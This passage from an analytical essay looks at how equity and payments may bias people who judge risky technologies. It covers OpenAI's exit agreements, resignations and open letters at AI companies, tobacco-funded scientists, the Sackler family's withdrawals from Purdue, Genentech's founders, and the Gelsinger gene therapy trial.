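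To separate the motives, we would need to compare employees who stood to make a lot from the sale with those who stood to make nothing. OpenAI had been growing fast, so its two-year bar on sales by new hires probably kept more than half of the 770 employees out of the December sale. Even if everyone who refused to sign was among those excluded, more than 80% of the excluded employees must have signed. The chance to sell that month therefore can't explain most of the signatures. But the excluded employees still had units that were worth more at $86 billion, and they could hope to sell later.

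The order in which people signed and employees' private messages from that weekend would also help, but neither is public. The order matters because those who signed after the first 500 were under more pressure to conform and took less of a risk.

Ilya Sutskever signed too, three days after helping to remove Altman, and said he deeply regretted his part in it. He may have been thinking of his stake or horrified to see the company he co-founded collapsing. Altman returned that week, and the sale went ahead early in 2024.

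### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreements

Money and loyalty both gave staff reason to sign the 2023 letter, but OpenAI's exit agreements made departing staff choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company.

Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in May 2024. She wrote that the agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars. Departing employees had sixty days to decide.

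This was an unusual condition, because people who leave a company normally forfeit only their unvested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He declined to sign. He later wrote that the equity he gave up was hard to value but had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Time put its value at about $2 million. If both figures are right, the family expected to have at most about $350,000 left.

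Kokotajlo wanted to keep the ability to publish criticism, though he did not yet have a particular one he wanted to make. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. He wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

Another former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his units but warned him that people who didn't sign could not take part in future tender offers. That would have left him with no practical way to sell his units.

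Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman responded within days of the first report, saying that the company had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it. Vox then found his signature on 2023 company documents that gave OpenAI this kind of power over equity. He may have signed without reading every clause, but he was still responsible for them. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

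Kokotajlo presumably kept his units as a result. He could not have known that when he refused, so his decision is still good evidence that he was willing to lose most of what his family owned. In June 2024 he and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter in which they argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and asked for protection for employees who warn the public about risks.

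### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In a post on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported that Anthropic employees must stay six months before any equity vests, so Coxon left with none.

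The size of his grant is not public. If it was $1 million of RSUs, like that of the hypothetical May 2026 recruit described earlier, he would have received about $176,000 of stock at the listing price by staying two more months. The whole grant would have been worth about $2.1 million at the December price, but he would have had to work at Anthropic until 2030 to receive it all.

Coxon said the financial cost barely affected his decision, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). This is plausible, and the decision was probably easier for him than for a colleague who had been there since 2023. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had been in their jobs for years and had presumably already received much of their stock. They gave up less of what their employer had promised them but may have had more to lose in future grants.

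Coxon still had equity in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he hadn't given it up. "I like money, bro," he replied, and agreed that it was "blood money". He also told Reich that he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he has not disclosed what the stake is worth.

A few days later, after people mocked him on social media, Coxon promised to donate the full value of his shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He did not name the organisations. His promise may have had more to do with the mockery than with his opinion of AI, which hadn't changed.

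Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still stood to gain if OpenAI's valuation rose, so he had a conflict of interest when he talked about the industry. But he was calling for political action to slow both companies down, which would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI stake.

His resignation is good evidence that he believes what he says about the danger, but much weaker evidence that he is right. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but was worried about what it would do under pressure. At Stanford he said he was not sure he should have left, because he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research.

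### What it cost to sign "Pacing the Frontier"

Most employees who are worried about AI have not resigned. In July 2026 more than 1,100 staff of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

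The signatories included four of the seven Anthropic founders listed in its prospectus: Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Christopher Olah. At the price investors had paid in May, the four together held about $57 billion of stock, so a 10% fall in the share price would have cost them about $5.7 billion.

Anthropic's share price rose by about a fifth between May and the end of September. It might have risen further without the letter, but there is no sign that the letter cost the signatories anything.

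Signing doesn't seem to have lost many of them their employer's goodwill either. OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Altman said the same week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, so their staff may have felt less secure about signing, although senior people from both companies did sign.

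Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a rough count of the share of staff who signed, based on LinkedIn headcounts.

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic had the highest share of staff who signed. If money alone decided who signed, we might expect it to have the lowest, because its staff's equity had grown fastest and depended entirely on AI. However, Anthropic has recruited many people from the AI safety movement, and its chief executive signed, so employees had little reason to think that signing would harm their careers.

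The request would also have cost shareholders little, since rules that slow every company equally might protect Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead. A petition asking Anthropic to stop while OpenAI continued would have been a much harder test of whether staff would risk their equity.

Mowshowitz admires the letter partly because its wording let people sign without agreeing that a slowdown is needed now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who had doubts, including Danny Sawyer of Google. He thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

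More than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the letter to bring Altman back, and about one in thirty signed this one. We can't attribute the difference to money, because the first letter concerned an emergency at their own company and the second a future policy. But the first letter shows how quickly staff can organise when their jobs and equity are both in danger.

### Staff who said nothing

Anthropic tries to find out how applicants would react if their equity became worthless. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) describes an interviewer asking one applicant how they would feel if the company gave up on AI for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another applicant wrote anonymously that they had said they would not be happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

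The question probably puts off some people who care mainly about money. But applicants also learn from it what to say, and some of them pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. They lose nothing by answering it, whereas the median employee would lose about $10 million if the stock went to zero, by Hill's estimate at the listing price.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there and said the company had no plan yet. According to The Free Press Journal, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. He said this about two months before Anthropic's listing, when investors were deciding what the company was worth.

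We know about Kokotajlo, Coxon and Hubinger because they spoke out, but nobody can count the people who had similar worries and kept quiet to protect their equity. Gizmodo reported that most people who left OpenAI gave in and signed the exit agreement, but someone with no complaint about the company would also have signed. The agreement prevented those who signed from explaining why they did.

In May 2024 OpenAI released former staff from their promise not to criticise the company, which was the closest thing to a test of whether the agreement had kept them quiet. If it had been the only thing holding many of them back, we might have expected a lot of them to speak at once. The letter that Kokotajlo signed the following month had 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. Those who stayed quiet may have had nothing to criticise. But they were still bound by confidentiality, and many still held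 units whose value depended on OpenAI's reputation, so they may have been waiting to sell in the next tender offer.

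## Tobacco and opioids: paid scientists and owning families

AI companies use equity to pay many of the people who judge their models. Tobacco companies paid their outside scientists in fees and research grants, while owners and top executives held the shares. Fees are personal income, but grants pay for assistants and equipment. A grant doesn't make a scientist rich, though it can build a career and give the scientist a reason to please whoever awards the next one. Published totals often combine fees and grants. The sums below are not adjusted for inflation, and US prices have roughly tripled since the mid-1980s.

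### Frederick Seitz and R.J. Reynolds

Frederick Seitz was a physicist who led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1960s and Rockefeller University until 1978. He became the principal scientific adviser to a medical research programme paid for by R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel cigarettes. The programme was worth $45 million, according to *Frederick Seitz (Deceased)*, a profile on DeSmog, a website that tracks climate-change denial.

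That money went to other researchers. Seitz himself earned about $585,000, according to company documents cited in Vanity Fair's *While Washington Slept*. SourceWatch's wiki entry *Frederick Seitz* says Reynolds paid him $65,000 in 1986 for six months' work. Nine payments of that size total $585,000, so he probably received the same sum each year for nine years. The average full professor in the US earned about $45,000 in 1986, and Seitz was still drawing a salary from Rockefeller.

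His fee was 1.3% of the money he helped give away. Influence over $45 million of other people's research budgets can also be a secondary interest, because it brings gratitude and standing, but nobody can assign it a dollar value.

Reynolds could benefit from honest research because it chose what to fund. "They didn't want us looking at the health effects of cigarette smoking," Seitz recalled. The programme instead paid for work on subjects such as stress and genetics, which Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, called "perfectly fine research, but off the point". The industry cited its research spending in advertisements that presented the evidence on smoking as mixed.

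It is hard to tell how much the fee influenced Seitz's opinions. In 2006, long after the contract ended, he still doubted that secondhand smoke was very harmful. He may always have thought so, or he may have grown attached to a view that suited the company that had paid him. Reynolds seems to have lost interest in his advice by 1989, when a Philip Morris memo relayed a Reynolds official's opinion that Seitz was "not sufficiently rational to offer advice".

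Seitz's university, Rockefeller, received $7.2 million between 1975 and 1988 from the company that became RJR Nabisco, about twelve times his fee, and another $655,000 from Brown & Williamson, according to Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996). A university spokesperson said the gifts came with no restrictions. In a 1992 American Medical Association survey, 52 of the 95 medical schools that replied had taken tobacco money. The largest grant was Philip Morris's promise of $225 million over 15 years to a new institute led by the biologist Sydney Brenner.

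### The Council for Tobacco Research

The tobacco companies also funded research jointly through the Council for Tobacco Research. The council was supposed to be independent, and a board of outside scientists assessed the main grant applications.

In the 1970s and 1980s the companies' lawyers bypassed that board to make "special project" grants to scores of scientists and research organisations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). The lawyers favoured researchers whose work might help the industry in court. SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects* explains that they could keep unwelcome results from the public by claiming attorney-client privilege. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*), examines the lawyers' role using confidential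 reports and memos.

Under this arrangement, a scientist who wanted funding for another special project had to convince a lawyer that the work was useful, whereas ordinary grant applicants must convince other scientists that their work is good.

SourceWatch's wiki entry *Carl C. Seltzer* reports that Seltzer, a Harvard anthropologist who doubted that smoking was a serious risk to the heart, received more than $2 million over about forty years, almost all of it from tobacco sources. That averages around $50,000 a year, but the total includes his research costs as well as his earnings, so his personal income from the industry was lower.

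Some payments were fees for writing. Industry lawyers offered the stress researcher Hans Selye $1,000 for a memorandum, which he agreed to write as long as he did not have to testify. In the early 1990s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, paid the biostatistician Nathan Mantel $10,000 for a letter in *JAMA* that criticised a study of secondhand smoke, according to a *St. Paul Pioneer Press* story reposted by the Media Awareness Project as *Big Tobacco Paid For Debunking*. A small note under the letter acknowledged support for the analysis. The newspaper counted 13 scientists who had received a total of about $156,000 for such letters and articles, an average of about $12,000 each.

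### Hans Eysenck's grants

Hans Eysenck, one of Britain's best-known psychologists, argued that some personality traits lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. If he was right, smoking itself might not be the cause.

The Independent's *Eysenck took pounds 800,000 tobacco funds* reports that Eysenck received almost £800,000 in research grants from tobacco sources between 1977 and 1989, or about £60,000 a year. His employer, the Institute of Psychiatry in London, received more than £2 million over the same period. The details came out because a clerk, Merrell Williams, secretly copied thousands of pages of industry documents and gave them to lawyers who were suing tobacco companies.

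More than £70,000 of Eysenck's funding came from Special Account 4, a fund that a New York law firm managed for the tobacco industry. One memo recommended paying him $26,600 for another year of "consultation research", which leaves unclear whether the money was a fee he could keep or a grant for research. Eysenck said he had not personally profited. Even if he kept everything from Special Account 4, it came to about £12,000 a year, probably less than his salary as a professor.

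Eysenck said, "As long as somebody pays for the research I don't care who it is." He and Ronald Grossarth-Maticek, who collected the data in Yugoslavia and Germany, reported that a short pamphlet and a few hours of discussion had cut deaths over 13 years from 82% to 32%. In *Personality and fatal diseases*, Pelosi (2019) described the results as unlike anything else in medical science and called for an inquiry. Later that year, King's College London, which Eysenck's institute had joined, judged 26 of his papers "unsafe". The psychologist David Marks, who campaigned for the inquiry, reports that the university extended its warning to 88 publications in October 2025.

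In 1980 a Reynolds scientist advised the tobacco industry to have nothing to do with Grossarth-Maticek. The German cigarette makers' association still paid at least 300,000 marks (about $210,000) for his work, and Pelosi quotes minutes in which the head of the association's scientific committee said it had been "worth the money" to find out that Grossarth-Maticek was a charlatan. Reynolds and Philip Morris later gave money to Eysenck's institute to continue the programme. SourceWatch's *Hans J. Eysenck* reproduces a Reynolds account that lists $139,022 for Eysenck's research in 1987 and $78,292 in 1988.

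Eysenck had published his theory by 1965, and the grants he received from 1977 helped him keep pursuing it after other scientists had lost interest. His case suggests that research money can accompany very poor science even when the scientist personally gains little or nothing, though his ambition and confidence in his theory may explain the poor science as much as the grants do.

### The seven executives

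On 14 April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told a US congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*, internal documents show that the industry had known since the 1960s that it was.

All seven ran subsidiaries, so any shares they received as pay were normally in a larger group. Most of these groups also sold other things.

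| Executive | Tobacco company | Parent company | The parent's other businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Campbell | Philip Morris USA | Philip Morris Companies | Food and beer |
| James Johnston | R.J. Reynolds Tobacco | RJR Nabisco | Biscuits and snacks |
| Thomas Sandefur | Brown & Williamson | BAT Industries | Insurance |
| Andrew Tisch | Lorillard | Loews | Insurance and hotels |
| Donald Johnston | American Tobacco | American Brands | Whiskey and golf equipment |
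| Edward Horrigan | Liggett | Brooke Group | Various smaller holdings |
| Joseph Taddeo | U.S. Tobacco | UST | Wine |

The executives' personal holdings are much harder to determine than those of Anthropic's founders, because a parent company's pay disclosures did not always include the head of a subsidiary, a role like Hassabis's at Google.

Hall and Liebman's *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* (1998) reports that in 1994 the median chief executive among the largest US companies made about $1 million in total if the company's shares fell 7% over the year, and about $5 million if they rose 20.5%. That is roughly $1.5 million for each 10% move in the share price. The head of a subsidiary would usually have had less at stake than the head of the parent company.

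Two of the seven were unusual. Andrew Tisch's father and uncle controlled Loews and owned roughly 30% of it, a stake worth around $1.5 billion when the company was worth about $5 billion. Andrew Tisch did not own all that himself, but a 10% fall in the share price would have cost his family about $150 million, perhaps a hundred times what a typical chief executive would have lost.

Edward Horrigan, whose letter is the source for the 1986 payment to Seitz, had previously run R.J. Reynolds. He left with a payout of about $46 million after investors bought RJR Nabisco in 1989, according to Burrough and Helyar's book *Barbarians at the Gate*. He could therefore have afforded to lose his job at Liggett when he testified to Congress five years later, but he gave the same answer as the other six. This is weak evidence that financial security doesn't make people candid, since he may have believed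 what he said, and he had a reputation and past decisions to defend.

Jeffrey Wigand, head of research at Brown & Williamson until the company dismissed him in 1993, chose to speak out. He had earned about $300,000 a year and later took a teaching job at around $30,000, according to Marie Brenner's 1996 profile, *The Man Who Knew Too Much*. After he left, the company accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement and threatened his severance benefits, including his family's health insurance, until he signed a stricter agreement. OpenAI's exit agreements used equity for a similar purpose. Wigand had no large stake to lose, but he badly needed the health insurance because one of his daughters was seriously ill.

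### What the Sackler family took out of Purdue

The families of two brothers, Mortimer and Raymond Sackler, each owned half of Purdue Pharma, which launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. Several family members sat on the board, so the owners helped supervise the drug's sale.

In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about how addictive OxyContin was. The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, then took far more money out of the company. Purdue commissioned an audit from the consultancy AlixPartners and filed it in court in December 2019. The audit put transfers to the family at about $1.3 billion between 1995 and 2007 and $10.7 billion between 2008 and 2017. The yearly average rose from about $100 million to more than $1 billion.

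Courts later used a slightly lower total of $10.4 billion, of which about $4.6 billion went to taxes. Purdue's legal form made the owners liable for tax on its profits, so the company paid out enough to cover it. The remaining $5.8 billion went to family trusts and other family-owned businesses, or about $2.9 billion for each branch.

A 2007 email from David Sackler, Raymond's grandson, to relatives suggests that fear of lawsuits was one reason for the withdrawals: "We're rich? For how long? Until which suits get through to the family?" Members of the family deny wrongdoing and say the payments were lawful.

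Whatever the motive, moving money from Purdue into trusts made it safer for the Sacklers, who would have lost whatever remained in the company when lawsuits bankrupted it in 2019. A court might still order the money's return. The family also had a strong interest in keeping sales high while the payments lasted. At the average rate, a 10% fall in the payments would have cost them about $100 million a year before tax.

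### What the family has agreed to pay back

The family paid $225 million in 2020 to settle civil claims by the US Justice Department. In 2021 family members offered about $4.3 billion in return for protection from lawsuits over opioids, and in 2022 they raised the offer to as much as $6 billion. The US Supreme Court rejected the plan in June 2024 because it would have shielded family members, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, from claimants who had not agreed to the plan.

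Under a new deal announced in January 2025, the Sackler family would give up Purdue and pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years, and the company would pay another $900 million. Later reports put the family's maximum at about $7 billion. A bankruptcy judge approved the plan in November 2025.

Spreading the $6.5 billion over 15 years costs the family less than paying it all at once. The schedule requires $1.5 billion at the start, then $500 million, $500 million and $400 million over the next three years. If the family pays the remaining $3.6 billion in equal amounts over the following 12 years, and could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money, the payments are worth about $5.1 billion at the start.

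That is a little less than the $5.8 billion the family kept after tax, not counting what it earned by investing the money. According to documents a House committee published in 2021, the family was worth about $11 billion, so the Sacklers will probably still have billions when they finish paying.

### Bonuses for the sales staff

Purdue's sales representatives, who visited doctors to promote OxyContin, owned none of the company. Van Zee's *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (2009) reports that in 2001 their salaries averaged $55,000 and their bonuses averaged $71,500. The bonuses ranged from $15,000 to nearly $240,000 and totaled $40 million.

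Purdue's sales representatives had no stake in the company, so a fall in its value would have cost them nothing directly. But more than half of their pay depended on sales, so a representative who warned doctors about addiction could have lost income within months. The owners might not have noticed the effect of one representative's warning.

The $40 million bonus pool for salespeople in 2001 was about 40% of the owners' average annual withdrawals up to 2007, which were about $100 million. Each salesperson received thousands of dollars, while each branch of the family received tens of millions. After 2008, each branch received about $290 million a year after tax, or about 4,000 times the average bonus of 2001.

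### Fees, payouts and ownership

The documented payments cover an enormous range.

| Recipient | Form of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Mantel | Fee for one letter | $10,000 |
| Frederick Seitz | Consulting fees, probably over nine years | $585,000 |
| Edward Horrigan | Payout on leaving RJR Nabisco | About $46 million |
| Each branch of the Sackler family | Owners' withdrawals over ten years, after tax | About $2.9 billion |

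Horrigan's payout was about 80 times what Seitz earned from the same company, and each Sackler branch took out about 60 times what Horrigan received. Each branch included several people, so the gap between Horrigan and any one Sackler was smaller.

Each of them would also have lost something different by calling the product dangerous. Seitz could have lost $65,000 a year and his role in the research programme, but he would not have lost more if cigarette sales then collapsed. An executive with shares could have lost the job and some of the shares' value. The Sacklers had no employer to fire them, but they would have borne almost all the cost of lower sales. They also had the most power to change how Purdue sold the drug.

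The size of a payment is a poor guide to how useful it is to the company, as studies of drug companies' gifts to doctors also suggest. Reynolds paid Horrigan far more than Seitz, but few people would have trusted a tobacco executive on medical research. Paying Seitz $65,000 a year let the company say that a former president of the National Academy of Sciences was advising its programme.

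## Genetic engineering: scientists with shares in their own field

In the 1970s molecular biologists had to judge the danger of a technology they were still developing, much as staff at AI companies do now. The technology was recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, reported that they had put foreign genes into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the genes as it multiplied.

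### The moratorium and Asilomar

*E. coli* lives in the human gut, so some biologists feared that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, also of Stanford, published a letter in *Science*. They asked colleagues around the world to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Cohen and Boyer both signed.

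In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments were still too dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's biomedical research, published rules based on this approach the following year.

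| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg and ten others call for a moratorium on some experiments |
| November 1974 | Stanford applies for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method |
| February 1975 | Asilomar meeting |
| April 1976 | Boyer and Robert Swanson found Genentech |
| June 1976 | NIH publishes its first rules |
| September 1978 | Genentech announces that bacteria have made human insulin |
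| January 1979 | First major relaxation of the NIH rules takes effect |
| October 1980 | Genentech lists on the stock market |
| Early 1980s | NIH exempts most experiments from special controls |

The scientists who signed the 1974 letter risked falling behind anyone who ignored it, and perhaps losing the credit for a discovery. They had little money at stake, since no company was yet selling anything made by genetic engineering.

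But the prospect of money was already there. Hughes's history of the company, *Genentech*, says that Cohen and Boyer "immediately foresaw" that bacteria could produce insulin and growth hormone. Stanford filed its patent application on 4 November 1974, between the letter and the Asilomar meeting, according to Great Patent's *Cohen and Boyer Patented the Tools That Built Biotech*. The date probably had more to do with patent law than with the moratorium, because US inventors have one year to apply after they publish. The patents eventually earned about $255 million in licence fees, but nobody at Asilomar could have known that.

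### Boyer's $500

Swanson, a young venture capitalist, persuaded Boyer to start a company that would use the technique to make drugs. According to MedCity News, Boyer said in a talk that he and his wife wrote a $500 cheque for a third of Genentech. Swanson also put in $500. The venture firm Kleiner Perkins paid $250,000 for an equal stake, 500 times what each founder paid, although some histories put its first investment at $100,000.

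Genentech listed on 14 October 1980. According to its own account, it sold a million shares at $35 each, and the price reached $88 within an hour and closed at $71.25. Later histories usually put Boyer's holding at about 925,000 shares, which would have been around an eighth of the company. Those shares would have been worth about $32 million at the listing price and $66 million at the close. Both values are estimates, because the share count is less certain than the prices.

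At the closing price, Boyer's stake was worth about $66 million, so a 10% fall would have cost him about $6.6 million. If the university paid him $50,000 a year, the stake was worth around 1,300 times his salary. US prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so his stake was worth about $260 million in today's money, slightly less than each Anthropic founder raised by selling shares in the listing.

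Genentech's staff also owned stock. In the DNA Learning Center's *Stock in Genentech, David Goeddel*, one of the company's leading scientists recalls that before the listing, colleagues grew excited as they multiplied their shares by the rumoured price. Boyer remained a professor throughout, and some of Genentech's earliest research took place in his university laboratory.

### Did the money loosen the rules?

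By the time the NIH relaxed its rules in 1979, Boyer and several other prominent biologists had a financial interest in looser rules. In 1980 Berg, who had organised the moratorium, co-founded the biotechnology company DNAX, which the drug company Schering-Plough bought two years later for $29 million. Someone who saw only this part of the record might conclude that scientists played down the danger once they could profit from the work.

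The evidence on safety had changed too. Scientists at the NIH put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected, and the viral DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. These experiments, run by government scientists, tested one of the fears behind the 1974 letter.

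Genentech may not have wanted looser rules in every respect. The 1976 rules tightly restricted work with genes taken from human cells, but Genentech's partners built the insulin gene from chemicals and so avoided most of the restrictions. A rival group from Harvard had to take its insulin experiments to a high-security military laboratory in England. The rules therefore helped Genentech win the race to make human insulin. But they also limited cultures to 10 litres, far too little to make a drug for sale, so any company with a product would have wanted that limit lifted.

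In the five decades since, nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the experiments that the 1974 letter described. The precautions may be part of the reason. But the NIH dropped most of them within a decade, and laboratories around the world have since done the same kind of work without the harm that Berg and his colleagues feared, so relaxing the precautions looks right in hindsight.

Biased people can still make a correct decision. Because the evidence for relaxing the rules was good, we can't know whether the biologists who held shares would have pushed for looser rules had it been worse. Neither the relaxation nor the absence of disasters proves whether money distorted anyone's judgment.

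We also learn little from the precedent about how people with large stakes behave in the early, uncertain stage of a technology. Boyer had no shares to lose when he signed the letter in 1974. Four of Anthropic's founders held about $57 billion of stock between them when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Asilomar shows that researchers can agree to hold back when this delays their work, but not whether they would have done so if the delay had also threatened their fortunes.

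### How common company ties became

Universities argued over whether they should own shares themselves. Harvard considered taking a minority stake in a new biotechnology company, but its professors and the press heavily criticised the plan. On 17 November 1980, about five weeks after Genentech's listing, Harvard's president announced that the university would not go ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service (1981).

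Individual professors were much less hesitant. In a study published in 1991, Sheldon Krimsky, who studied science policy at Tufts University, and two colleagues searched company documents and directories for academics with ties to 889 biotechnology companies. They found 832 who advised, managed or owned a large part of at least one. About 31% of the biology department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had such a tie, as did 37% of the 359 geneticists and biomedical scientists they checked from the National Academy of Sciences. These figures are probably too low, because companies seldom publish the names of ordinary consultants or small shareholders.

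For a study published in 1996, Krimsky's team started from scientific papers. They took 789 articles that 14 journals had published in 1992, all with a first or last author at a Massachusetts university or research institution. They then searched for three kinds of interest:

- a patent or patent application closely related to the article
- a seat on a biotechnology company's scientific advisory board
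- a role as an officer, director or major shareholder of a company in the same line of work

At least one author had one of these interests in 34% of the articles. The Scientist's *Studies Call Attention To Ethics Of Industry Support* reported that virtually none of the articles mentioned it. Massachusetts had unusually many biotechnology companies, so the national figure was probably lower. Krimsky also counted ties rather than dollars, so a professor with a minor patent counted the same as a founder with millions in stock.

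Neither study tested whether the ties changed anyone's results. *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* (Blumenthal et al., 1986), a survey of faculty at 40 universities, came a little closer. Faculty with industry funding published more and earned more than colleagues without it, but they were also much more likely to say that their work had produced trade secrets and that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects. The survey couldn't establish that the money caused these differences, since companies may prefer to fund productive scientists who are already interested in commercial problems.

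### James Wilson and Genovo

A death in a clinical trial led to the most closely examined case of a biologist with a large stake in his own research. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of a rare liver disorder called OTC deficiency, which he mostly controlled with diet and medicine. He volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), where doctors infused him in September 1999 with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. He died four days later from a severe immune reaction to the virus.

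James Wilson ran the institute responsible for the trial. In 1992 he had co-founded Genovo, which had the right to market his gene therapy discoveries. Wilson and his immediate family owned 30% of Genovo, and Penn owned 3.2%, according to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*. Genovo paid Wilson's institute more than $4 million a year, which The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000) put at 20% of the institute's funding.

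Penn had known about the conflict for years. In 1995 its conflict-of-interest committee asked how Wilson could avoid bias when his research concerned a problem "in which he has a financial interest in the outcome". A draft of the minutes also asked how he and Penn could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final version left that question out. The committee let him keep his shares but removed their voting rights and barred him from Genovo's scientific advisory board. He also gave up his right to royalties on Genovo's products.

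The restrictions reduced Wilson's control of the company, but non-voting shares rise and fall in value just as voting shares do. The consent form Gelsinger signed stated that Wilson, Penn and Genovo had a financial interest in a successful outcome. Such a disclosure was highly unusual at the time, but the form gave no amounts.

### What the sale of Genovo brought him

In August 2000, eleven months after Gelsinger's death, Targeted Genetics, a gene therapy company in Seattle, agreed to buy Genovo with its own shares. The deal was worth $67 million at the previous day's share price, according to Seachrist of the trade publication BioWorld. Steinbrook reports that Wilson was due stock worth about $13.5 million and Penn $1.4 million. Wilson said he had no part in the decision to sell.

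A 30% share of $67 million would have been $20 million, but Wilson received $13.5 million because the holders of some preferred shares were paid first. According to Targeted Genetics' *Form 8-K* (2000), two of these holders took about 3.3 million of the 6.63 million shares that the company issued. Thirty percent of the rest is about a million shares, which were worth about $13.5 million at the price the day after the announcement.

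If he kept all of them, their value changed as follows. The last two prices come from Targeted Genetics' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-3 Registration Statement* (2002) and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-3 Registration Statement* (2002).

| Date | Share price | Value of a million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2000 | $10.13 | $10.1 million |
| 9 August 2000 | $13.56 | $13.6 million |
| 22 January 2002 | $2.57 | $2.6 million |
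| 21 August 2002 | $0.82 | $0.8 million |

Wilson probably couldn't have sold all his stock near its peak. A substantial part of the new stock that Genovo's larger shareholders received was locked up for up to 30 months, with some released earlier. The $13.5 million reported in the press was the value of his stake on paper, and how much he received is unknown. A 10% fall in the share price would have cut that value by about $1.4 million. If he earned $300,000 a year, the stake was worth about 45 times his salary.

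### Did the stake affect the trial?

According to Steinbrook, investigators found that the researchers should not have enrolled Gelsinger, because his liver was not working well enough on the day of the infusion. The researchers should also have paused the trial earlier, when other volunteers showed signs of liver damage. They did not promptly tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about new animal tests that suggested a significant risk, and they did not mention in the consent form that monkeys had died after much higher doses of a similar virus.

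All these mistakes helped keep the trial going, as we would expect if Wilson's stake had influenced him. But there are other explanations. Some of the research nurses were running three trials at once. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH received almost 700 overdue or new reports of serious problems in gene therapy trials elsewhere, so poor reporting was common in the field. Many of those researchers may have had company ties too, but few can have owned 30% of a company.

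Wilson at first insisted that potential financial gain had played no role in any clinical decision, but he was less sure in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (2009). He still argued that Genovo had given the trial no direct support, whereas Steinbrook lists the company as one of the main funders of the research and of Wilson's laboratory. Both accounts could be right if Genovo paid for the laboratory and the NIH paid for the trial itself. Wilson also noted that the disease was too rare to interest Genovo much commercially, but conceded that a successful trial could have raised the company's value by showing investors that gene therapy worked.

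He concluded that the influence of financial conflicts is "very difficult to rule out", including in his own trial. Such admissions are rare, although he wrote the article as part of a 2005 settlement with the US government, in which he accepted limits on his clinical research without admitting wrongdoing. He also wrote that scientists want recognition from their colleagues, and that he could not convincingly separate that motive from the financial one. He would probably have wanted the trial to succeed almost as much if he had owned no shares.

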